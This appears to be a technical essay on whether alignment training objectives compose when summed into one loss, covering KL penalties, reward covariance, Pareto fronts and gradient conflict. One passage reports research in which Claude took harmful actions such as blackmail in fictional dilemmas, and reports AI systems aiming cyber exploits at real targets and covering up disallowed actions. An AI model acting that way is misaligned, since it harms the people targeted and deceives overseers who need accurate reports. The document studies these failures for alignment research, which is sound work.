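# Do alignment training objectives compose when added together in one loss?

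## What gets added together, and what it would mean to compose

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. Developers usually want the finished model to do several things, such as help users, refuse dangerous requests and keep its old skills. They commonly write one formula for each aim and add the formulas together. Alignment objectives compose if each formula still has its intended effect when added to the others.

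Adding objectives together is popular because it is easy. An optimiser computes the *gradient* of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a team can add a new *term* (one summand of the objective), multiplied by a *weight*, to an old loss without changing the rest of the code. But all the terms act on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the total can raise one of the terms.

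### A typical stack

Most of the objectives at issue belong to the stage after pretraining, in which a model that has learned to predict text learns to behave in particular ways. In reinforcement learning the model counts as a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$: for a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ scores responses, and training shifts probability toward those that score well. A *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, serves as an anchor. A typical objective, which training tries to maximise, is

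$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The term with $\beta$ is the *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Maximizing reward alone would push the probability of A to 1. With $\beta=1$, the sum of reward and penalty is highest when A has probability 0.73, and with $\beta=0.1$, when A has probability above 0.999.

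Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive how the penalty changes a single update. It replaces each response's reward in the gradient with an effective reward, $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example with $\beta=1$, when A's probability is 0.9, its effective reward has fallen from 1 to 0.41 and B's has risen from 0 to 1.61, so the next update moves probability back toward B. When A's probability is 0.73, both effective rewards are 0.62 and the probabilities stop changing. A term like this, which restrains the model instead of rewarding a behaviour, is called a *regulariser*.

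The $\gamma$ term is an *auxiliary loss*, meaning that it serves a secondary purpose. It raises the probability of text $z$ from a dataset $D$ of either ordinary pretraining text or human-written demonstrations, usually to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a well-known early version of this three-part sum, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward came from a separate model that OpenAI had trained on human rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. The KL penalty kept the policy close to a version already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so that it would not over-optimise an imperfect reward model. OpenAI added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning on customers' prompts had lowered scores on several public language benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$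 was a simpler remedy, but it reduced the reward considerably, and scores on the reading benchmarks SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. A suitable pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ restored both scores with little loss of reward. The two terms were therefore not interchangeable, even in this early and fairly simple setup, although both limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

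To limit harmful answers, developers often add a harm score $c(x,y)$ from a model trained to rate harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, which aims to maximise the reward $r$ while keeping the average harm score below a threshold $d$. Safe-RLHF maximises $r-\lambda(c-d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. If $\lambda$ were fixed, $d$ would only add a constant, and the objective would be a plain weighted sum in which enough extra helpfulness could offset any amount of harm. Pandit and colleagues do fix $\lambda$, but they penalise only the excess over the threshold, $\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem keeps this excess below $\epsilon$ whenever $\lambda\ge 1/\epsilon$, so a weight of 20 is enough for a tolerance of 0.05. In practice they use a moderate weight, which gives a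 looser bound, and the bound applies only to the average across responses.

A component of the combined loss can itself be trained on a sum of objectives. The cost model in Safe-RLHF trains on two terms, one that ranks pairs of responses by harmfulness and one that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairs but five labels. Pandit and colleagues construct a five-response example in which the ranking term pushes a response labeled "safe" into the unsafe range. A harm penalty built on that model would then penalize a harmless answer, even if it combined well with the other terms.

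### Three tests of composition

A *scalarization* is any rule that combines several objectives into one number to optimise, and the weighted sum is the simplest. There are at least three reasonable tests of whether a scalarization "works", and a model can pass one while failing another.

The single-term test compares how each term's own metric moves under the combined loss with how it moves when developers train on that term alone. If the metric improves less, or gets worse, because another term is present, that is *interference*. The test needs care with regularisers. A model that starts at the reference and trains on the KL penalty alone does not move, so adding any useful reward will increase the divergence. Developers intend this when they combine the two terms, so it should not count as a fault.

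The weight test asks whether raising a term's weight moves its metric in the intended direction. This matters most to the people who do the training, since the weights are the controls they have. It is also a weaker demand than it looks. Write the objective as $A+wB$, where $B$ is the term in question. Let $\theta_1$ be the best model at weight $w$ and $\theta_2$ the best at a larger weight $w'$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

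$$A_1+wB_1\ge A_2+wB_2,\qquad A_2+w'B_2\ge A_1+w'B_1.$$

Adding the two lines gives $(w'-w)(B_2-B_1)\ge 0$, so $B_2\ge B_1$. At a true maximum, increasing a term's weight can never make that term worse. If the term does get worse in practice, then training stopped short of the maximum, the code optimised a different function, or the evaluation metric differs from the term in the objective.

The Pareto test applies only to the final model. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Take three models with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is off the front, because each of the others beats it on one score and matches it on the other. The test doesn't rank the first two, because each is better on one score and worse on the other. In real training nobody knows where the front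 lies, so experimenters compare a model with the others they have trained. If one of those is better on every objective, the model is off the front, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is on it.

A model on the front can still fail the single-term test if the goals compete. It is also possible for every weight to have its intended effect while all the resulting models sit well inside the front, each worse than some model that a different method would have found.

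### Why the single-term run is the baseline

Comparing a model trained on several objectives only with the model before training can hide interference between those objectives. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Training on a weighted sum of all three raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set by about 0.34, to 0.359. Training on the accuracy reward alone raised it to 0.535, so adding the other two rewards lowered final accuracy by about a third.

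Another possible baseline is the highest score during the same run, but it can misattribute a drop in score and miss a lower peak. Lu and Jiang use it for their formal definition, which flags interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. Accuracy fell 0.141 from its peak under the three-part sum, but it also fell 0.059 in the accuracy-only run, since reinforcement learning is somewhat unstable even with one reward. A peak-based measure would attribute the whole 0.141 to the other rewards. It would also ignore the difference between the two peaks, which their figures show at roughly 0.59 for accuracy alone and 0.50 for the sum. That difference accounts for about half of the gap in final accuracy between the two runs.

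The single-term runs also showed that training on one term can improve another term's metric. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy from about 0.02 to 0.134, while training on conciseness alone brought it to zero. Neither run produced a model anyone would want, but a single-term run is only meant to be a baseline for its own term's metric. It needs the same starting model, data and number of steps as the combined run. This requires one extra run per term, which is expensive for a large model.

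Training on each term alone is also useful because a term can miss its aim on its own, and without the solo run that failure looks exactly like interference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%, so much of the shortfall came from what the examples taught. Training on examples close to the test could also improve results on that test without improving them on separate audits.

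Kutasov and colleagues report that their better methods "stack", but they mostly applied them as successive stages of training rather than as terms added in one loss. Unwanted behaviour also persists. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and sees a growing need to trace the root causes of such behaviour. We cannot tell from misconduct in a finished model alone whether a term failed on its own or lost its effect when combined with the others. A term can also pass all three tests on its own metric without achieving its purpose, if its effect is limited to cases close to its training examples.

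### Three causes of failure

If the single-term run went well and the combined run did not, the cause may be a real trade-off, where no policy this model could learn does well on both objectives. InstructGPT's developers faced this conflict when users asked for something harmful, because a more helpful answer was also a more harmful one. They told raters of the training data to prioritise helpfulness, and later told raters of the final model to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. No optimiser can remove such a conflict, so someone has to choose a point on the Pareto front.

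In a collision, by contrast, a policy that is good on every count exists, but training fails to reach it because the terms interfere with each other during the run. Lu and Jiang's results on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, suggest a collision in the older model. With the same three rewards and training procedure, eight of the ten scalarization methods they tried improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, so these goals are not inherently incompatible. This evidence is indirect, because the older model may lack the ability to solve the problems in few words, in which case its trade-off is real. Direct evidence would be a second run of the older model from the same starting point, using another method, that ended better on all three.

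The remaining cause is an implementation that optimises something other than the written sum. The code can compute the KL penalty incorrectly, or a normalisation step can rescale the rewards and unintentionally change their weights. Even correct code departs a little from the formula, because popular algorithms clip large updates for stability. Lu and Jiang checked whether clipping caused their results and found that it did not, at least in their setup. Without clipping, their definition flagged 19 of 30 runs on MATH-500. With GRPO, a clipped method that scores each response against a group of others to the same prompt, it flagged 21 of 30, nearly all on the same two models as before.

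Other suspected causes need other checks, and the easiest is to run the code on a case small enough to solve by hand. In the two-response example above, with $\beta=1$, correct code must converge to a probability of 0.73 for response A.

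## What a weighted sum of rewards aims at

In the example with two responses and $\beta=1$, the best policy under one reward and a KL penalty gives response A a probability of 0.73. The same calculation works for any number of rewards and responses. It gives an exact formula for the best policy under a weighted sum, which we can use to work out when adding one reward will lower another.

Take rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, and write $s(y)=\sum_k w_k r_k(y)$ for the combined score of a response to some fixed prompt. The aim is to maximise

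$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

over every possible probability distribution $q$ on responses. The best choice is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(s(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a two-line proof. Solving the formula for the score gives $s(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

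*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The same exponential form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the version with several weighted objectives.

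Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the formula splits into one factor per reward:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\prod_k e^{\,w_k r_k(y)/\beta}.$$

Adding rewards in the objective therefore multiplies their factors in the policy. With every $w_k/\beta$ equal to 1, a response that scores 1 on one reward and 0 on another gains a factor of 2.72 over a response that scores 0 on both, and a response that scores 1 on both gains a factor of 7.39. Each reward contributes the same factor as it would alone, and in that limited sense the terms compose perfectly. But a reward's average does not carry over from training on that reward alone, because the other factors change how often the model gives each response. The formula also depends on the weights only through the ratios $w_k/\beta$, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

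### How one weight moves another reward

Differentiating $\log\pi^*(y)$ with respect to the weight $w_j$ gives $(r_j(y)-\mathbb{E}[r_j])/\beta$, where the average comes from the constant $Z$. A small increase in $w_j$ therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above average on $r_j$ and less likely if it scores below. Multiplying by $r_i(y)$ and averaging over responses gives the effect on any other reward:

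$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_i]}{\partial w_j}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j).$$

The covariance is positive if responses that score above average on one reward also tend to score above average on the other. It is computed over the responses to a single prompt, under the best policy at the current weights, and then averaged if there are many prompts. Two rewards that are both low on hard prompts and high on easy ones do not have a positive covariance for that reason alone, because the comparison is within each prompt.

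When $i=j$, the covariance is the variance of $r_j$, which cannot be negative. This agrees with the earlier proof that, at a true maximum, raising a term's weight never makes that term worse. But when the variance is close to zero, raising the weight barely changes the term. This happened in a safety experiment by Lu and Jiang, where the classifier used as a harmlessness reward already gave the untrained model 0.999 out of 1.

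The formula is also symmetric in $i$ and $j$. If slightly increasing the safety weight reduces helpfulness, an equal increase in the helpfulness weight reduces safety by the same amount. Because the covariance depends on how often the model gives each response, two rewards can conflict in one model and not in another.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B, (0, 1) for C and (0, 0) for D, and let $\beta=1$. The table compares average helpfulness when we optimise helpfulness alone and when we add safety at the same weight. The last column gives the probability of A, the only response that is both helpful and safe, when we use both rewards.

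| Reference probabilities of A, B, C, D | Each weight | Helpfulness, alone | Helpfulness, with safety | Probability of A, with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 |
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.556 | 0.129 |
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.892 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0 |

With the uniform reference, the two rewards are independent, so their covariance is zero and adding safety leaves helpfulness at 0.731.

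In the second row, the reference model is usually either helpful or safe, but rarely both. Multiplying its probabilities by 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1 gives 0.369, 1.223, 1.223 and 0.050, which add up to 2.866. A and B make up 0.556 of that total, so helpfulness has risen from 0.5 by only 0.056, about a quarter of the 0.231 it gained when optimised alone. Optimising helpfulness alone works mostly by moving probability from C to B. When safety has the same weight, B and C have equal total scores, so the objective doesn't favour either. The gain then comes only from making A more likely and D less likely, and it is small because A was rare to begin with.

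The covariance formula accounts for the whole drop in the helpfulness reward, from 0.731 under the policy that is best for helpfulness alone to 0.556 when safety has a weight of 1. As the safety weight rises from 0 to 1, the covariance between the two rewards starts at −0.157 and ends at −0.180. Its average over that range is −0.175, which equals the change in the helpfulness reward.

This counts as interference under the single-term test, but the KL penalty causes it rather than a conflict between helpfulness and safety, since A is the best response on both counts. The reference model seldom gives A, so moving probability to it incurs a large penalty. At weights of 5, the rewards outweigh the penalty and helpfulness reaches 0.946, compared with 0.993 when it is trained alone, so the interference has mostly gone. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference has grown from 0.06 to 2.34,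 which may be unacceptable to a developer who added the penalty because the reward models were unreliable.

Larger weights help only if the reference model sometimes gives a response that is both helpful and safe. In the last row, it never gives A. Multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves zero, so helpfulness stays at 0.5 however large the two equal weights become. The average also hides that users would get a helpful but unsafe response half the time and a safe but useless one the other half.

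### One update at a time

The closed form describes where training would end. Lu and Jiang apply the same mathematics to a single update. They replace the reference model with the current policy $p$ and penalise distance from that, with $1/\eta$ in the place of $\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The best next policy is then proportional to $p(y)\exp(\eta\,s(y))$, and for a small step the average of reward $r_m$ changes by

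$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim p}(r_m,s)\big]$$

plus an error of order $\eta^2$. They name this the local covariance law. A reward rises if the responses with a high combined score also tend to have a high $r_m$, and it falls if they tend to have a low one.

For a weighted sum, the covariance is $w_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)$ plus $w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$ for every other reward $r_j$. The first term always pushes $r_m$ up, so $r_m can still rise despite some negative covariance with the others. In the second row of the table, helpfulness starts with a variance of 0.25 and a covariance with safety of −0.20. With equal weights, the total is 0.05. Doubling only the safety weight makes it −0.15, so the first step would lower helpfulness.

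Lu and Jiang illustrate a failure with a model that gives only two responses to a prompt, one good and one bad by the standard of some reward $r_m$. If the combined score ranks the bad one higher, each step adds $\eta(s_{\text{bad}}-s_{\text{good}})$ to the log-odds of the bad response, and $r_m$ falls at every step. Suppose accuracy, clarity and conciseness each have a weight of one third. A long, messy, correct answer scores 1/3, and a short, tidy, wrong one scores 2/3. If the wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.1 and $\eta=1$, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.24 after ten steps and to 0.01 after twenty. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is $-p(1-p)/3$, where $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer. It is about −0.03 at the start, reaches −0.083 when the two answers are equally likely, and returns to nearly zero as the wrong answer becomes almost certain, so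 a covariance near zero can mean that accuracy has already collapsed.

With a third kind of response, the sign can change partway through a run. Suppose an untrained model produces nonsense 90% of the time, long correct answers 9% of the time and short, tidy, wrong answers 1% of the time. Each of the three rewards has a weight of 1, so these responses score 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is then the probability of a correct answer multiplied by one minus the average score. At first the average score is 0.11, and correct answers gain probability because they score higher than the nonsense that makes up most responses. As the nonsense disappears, the average score rises past 1, and correct answers then lose probability to the tidy wrong ones. With $\eta=0.25$, accuracy rises from 0.09 to 0.32 after nine steps, then falls to 0.06 after twenty.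 The weights and rewards stay the same throughout, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in the mix of responses.

The accuracy curve in Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs also rose and then fell, but their measurements do not show that the covariance caused this. They recorded the covariances during training on several tasks. The clearest match was on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as length limits. The helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction-following gained 0.19. The fall is small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs.

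On the mathematics problems, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, but accuracy still ended well below its peak. In a summarisation task, a reward for covering the content of a reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, with a negative covariance on about 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law describing only one small step. That explanation seems incomplete, because accuracy would have kept rising if the law had described each step well and the covariance had stayed positive. The steps may have been too large for the approximation, or averages over the whole run may have hidden a period near the end when negative covariances were more common. Another possible cause is that the law lets the probabilities for each prompt change independently, whereas in a real network an update for one prompt alters the responses to others.

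### Which trade-offs the weights can reach

When the goals conflict, developers would like to choose a point on the Pareto front by setting the weights. Whether they can reach every point on the front this way depends on which policies are available.

This paragraph leaves out the KL penalty. On a given prompt, a policy's average value for each reward is the average of its responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that uses one model with probability $t$ and another with probability $1-t$ therefore has average rewards on the straight line between those of the two models. If all such mixtures are available, the set of achievable reward vectors is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every point on the front of a convex set then has a straight line through it, or a plane for three rewards, with none of the set beyond it. The direction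 perpendicular to that line or plane gives the weights for which the point is optimal.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the achievable set is also convex for tasks with many steps, in which each action affects the later ones, provided that policies may choose actions at random. (Haoye Lu is not the Lu of the covariance law.) These tasks are harder to analyse, and researchers had long believed that the set could have an irregular shape. Convexity implies that any policy that is best for some strictly positive weights is on the front, and that every policy on the front is best for some weights, a few of which may be zero.

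Even when suitable weights exist for a trade-off, setting them does not necessarily produce it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions, whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two is on the Pareto front. With equal weights, all the mixtures tie at 0.5, so the weighted sum does not select any of them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always takes the second action. The set of achievable rewards has flat sides and corners, and Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner.

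Adding a strongly concave term, one that curves downward everywhere by at least some minimum amount, removes this problem. Lu and colleagues use entropy, which is larger when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, and prove that each set of weights then has a single best outcome that changes continuously with the weights. The KL penalty has the same effect in language model training. In the two-action example with a uniform reference and weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the favoured action has a probability of 0.65 when $\beta=0.1$ and 0.998 when $\beta=0.01$. With a weak KL penalty, a small change in the weights can therefore move the policy almost entirely from one action to the other. A stronger penalty makes this shift more gradual but holds the policy nearer to the reference. Lu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on a simulated hopping robot, where the largest entropy coefficient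 they tried reduced the final performance.

Qiu and colleagues prefer to replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each reward's shortfall from the best value it could reach alone by that reward's weight, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall. In their example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lead to rewards of (0.6, 0.4), and other weights select other points on the same line.

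The convexity result depends on allowing random mixtures of policies. Without them, the achievable set is a scatter of separate points and can have dents, so experiments with deterministic policies can appear to contradict the result. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a weighted sum with eleven settings of the weights, and it failed to find the solutions in the dented parts of the front. The experiments used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and takes the highest, so it produces a deterministic policy. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the corners of the convex set are deterministic policies, and with $K$ objectives a mixture of at most $K$ of them on the front is enough to optimise any scalarization that always prefers an improvement in one objective when the others are unchanged.

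Language models sample their responses at random unless the sampling temperature is zero, which makes them always take the most likely next token. But a combination of average rewards that a model can reach only by mixing different kinds of responses may be a poor target. A model that is helpful but unsafe half the time, and safe but unhelpful the other half, has the same averages as one whose every response is moderately helpful and moderately safe, so the weighted sum gives both models the same score.

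### Policies limited by a network's parameters

The convexity argument assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available. A network with a fixed set of parameters cannot produce every distribution over responses, so it may be able to produce two distributions but not a mixture of them.

A very small model shows how this creates a dent. It writes two tokens, each either $a$ or $b$, and its only parameter is the probability $p$ of writing $a$, which is the same in both positions. The response $aa$ earns rewards of (1, 0), $bb$ earns (0, 1), and the other two earn nothing. The average rewards are therefore $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.5$ they are (0.25, 0.25), and this point is on the front, since any change in $p$ raises one reward and lowers the other. But the weighted sum $w_1p^2+w_2(1-p)^2$ curves upward in $p$, so for all positive weights its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$,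 never at $p=0.5$. A model whose second token could depend on its first could do better by writing $aa$ half the time and $bb$ the other half, for average rewards of (0.5, 0.5).

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed the same difficulty in two-layer linear networks that predict several quantities from a shared layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all the tasks at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights reach it. If the layer is narrower, improving performance on one task can worsen it on another. For the two extremes of this case, a layer with one unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks, they proved that the achievable set consists of several curved surfaces joined together. Points with balanced performance can lie in the valleys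 where these surfaces meet, and no choice of weights reaches those points.

Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, using a model that predicts three torques through a shared layer of one unit. They trained 100,000 models, each with randomly chosen weights on the three tasks. The results clustered at the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the model does well on one or two tasks and neglects the rest, and left a large area in the middle empty. Two methods that combine the gradients differently reached that middle area. They also prove that choosing at random between two trained networks fills in the dents in the front, so that some choice of weights reaches each point on it.

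It is unclear how much this matters for language models, since a large model has far more capacity than a layer with a single unit. Hu and colleagues also note that plain weighted sums matched or beat more elaborate methods in other researchers' experiments, and they call for a new theory to explain why. Still, their result shows that we cannot assume the guarantee for unrestricted policies holds for a network. Balanced models may exist even if a sweep over weights finds only lopsided ones.

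### Imperfect rewards and unfinished training

The rewards in all of these formulas are the ones the code computes, including any errors. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.3, then with a weight of 1 and $\beta=0.1$ the best policy makes that response about 20 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. If two reward models, each with a weight of 1, overrate the same response by 0.3, the two factors of 20 multiply and the response becomes about 400 times as likely as it should be.

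The covariance formula also applies to the quality developers care about. If $u$ is a response's true usefulness, raising the weight of $r_j$ changes the average of $u$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(u,r_j)/\beta$ per unit of weight. Nobody can measure this change directly, but it can be negative even while every reward in the sum is rising. The rewards in Lu and Jiang's experiments are mostly simple rules, and they give some idea of how far rewards can differ from usefulness. Their helpfulness reward on IFEval counts words, up to a limit of 150, and their conciseness reward favours responses shorter than the running average, so part of the conflict between the two is built into the scoring. In the summarisation task, "faithfulness" measures how much of the summary's wording also appears in a reference summary, so a very short summary can score well while telling the reader almost nothing. The faithfulness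 score rose from about 0.16 to 0.79 while the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four.

The closed form also assumes that training converges. Starting from the reference model, $T$ exact steps of size $\eta$ with no KL penalty produce the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\eta T s)$. This is the optimum of the penalised objective with $\beta=1/(\eta T)$, so stopping early has the same effect as a strong penalty. In the second row of the table, stopping at $\eta T=1$ would leave helpfulness at 0.556, and continuing to $\eta T=5$ would raise it to 0.946. Some interference in a short run may therefore disappear with more training.

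An exact step raises the probability of every high-scoring response, including ones the model has never produced, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples. Suppose the model whose accuracy rose to 0.32 and then fell had a fourth possible response that was correct, clear and concise, with a starting probability of one in 10,000. Exact steps would raise its probability, and accuracy after twenty steps would be 0.61 instead of 0.06. A run that drew 800 responses to the prompt from the starting model would have only about an 8% chance of sampling it. If it didn't, training would continue towards the short wrong answer, unless the model learned from other prompts to be correct, clear and concise at once.

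Lu and Jiang reach a related conclusion about why the same three rewards conflict in one model and improve together in another. Training can stall if the gradient becomes small while the combined score is still far below its maximum, so they look for conditions that rule this out. Their lower bound on the gradient contains the odds of the best response, $p^*/(1-p^*)$, where $p^*$ is its current probability. The odds fall from 1 when $p^*$ is 0.5 to about 0.05 when $p^*$ is 0.05. If they are too low, the bound is zero or negative and no longer rules out a stall, so training may settle near a policy that satisfies only the easier rewards. This does not prove that their older models stalled. The other quantities in the bound take too much computation to calculate for a current language model, and Lu and Jiang offer it mainly as an explanation.

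## Gradient conflict between terms

*Gradient conflict* occurs when the gradients of two terms point in partly opposite directions. It is the usual explanation when a summed loss performs worse than its terms do separately. Although gradient conflict is simple to measure, the measurements are easy to misinterpret.

### The effect of one step on each term

Write each term as a loss $L_i$, so that lower is better, with weight $w_i$ and gradient $g_i$. (A reward becomes a loss when we reverse its sign.) One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_j w_j g_j$. A small change in the parameters alters a loss by the dot product of its gradient with that change, so

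$$\Delta L_i\approx-\eta\sum_j w_j\,(g_i\cdot g_j).$$

The part with $j=i$ is $-\eta w_i\|g_i\|^2$, which always lowers the loss. Each of the other parts lowers it if $g_i\cdot g_j$ is positive and raises it if $g_i\cdot g_j$ is negative. The dot product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a negative cosine means conflict. The rule has the same form as the covariance law, with dot products of gradients in place of covariances.

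Suppose two terms each have a weight of 1, with gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.6,0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is −0.6. Their sum is $(0.4,0.8)$, whose dot product with each of them is 0.4. Both losses therefore fall, but at 40% of the rate each would have alone. Conflict of this kind slows training without making either term worse.

If $g_2$ is three times as long, $(-1.8,2.4)$, the cosine is still −0.6, but the sum is now $(-0.8,2.4)$. Its dot product with $g_1$ is −0.8, so $L_1$ rises, while $L_2$ still falls at 80% of the rate it would if trained alone. With a cosine of −0.6, $L_1$ gets worse whenever $w_2g_2$ is more than 1.67 times as long as $w_1g_1$. Setting $w_2$ to one third would undo the change in length and let both terms improve again, but the gradients would still conflict. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is because a positive weight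 changes the size of the cross term but never its sign.

Gradient lengths differ a lot in practice. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks in a reinforcement learning mixture produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the updates. The tasks with larger gradients did not necessarily improve more, and some improved much less.

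Yu and colleagues' experiments had an even larger imbalance. They trained agents on a GRPO loss plus a *distillation* loss, which uses a teacher's probabilities to guide the model's choice of tokens. The teacher was the same model with extra advice in its prompt. In one set of runs on simulated household tasks, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1% as long as the GRPO gradient. By the first-order rule, even a directly opposed distillation gradient would slow the decrease in the GRPO loss by only about 1%, but the distillation loss would rise whenever the cosine between the two gradients was below about −0.01.

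### How often gradients conflict

Researchers often summarise conflict over a run as a *conflict ratio*, which *ACE-SQL* (2026) defines as the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report such a ratio in *Decouple before Integration* for joint training on mathematics with GRPO and *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of given solutions. The ratio averaged 0.505 over 100 steps with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513 in every ten-step window, which they take as a sign of persistent conflict.

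But a ratio of 0.505 is what we would expect from two unrelated losses, since two unrelated directions have a negative cosine about half the time. Yuan and colleagues do not define their ratio. If it is instead the share of individual parameters on which the two gradients have opposite signs, chance would also give about half. The same objection applies to their comparison of two finished models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training moved 44.91% of the parameters in opposite directions, slightly less than unrelated changes would produce if every parameter moved.

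Training on both losses together did worse than training on either alone. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the combined model averaged 40.1, against 44.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 45.5 for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2, so the two are not inherently incompatible. The conflict ratio doesn't explain why adding them failed. A difference in scale might, since supervised fine-tuning moved the parameters about 30 times as far as reinforcement learning did. Some of that gap may come from the learning rates, though. In the models that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves, the rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times the rate for reinforcement learning.

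Yu and colleagues also found a ratio close to half, with a negative cosine between the GRPO and distillation gradients in 1,322 of 2,741 minibatches (48.2%) on a simulated shopping site. To tell conflict from chance, we need the size of the cosines as well as their signs. Cosines of −0.001 and −0.6 each count as one conflict, but if the gradients have equal length, the first slows both terms by 0.1% and the second by 60%.

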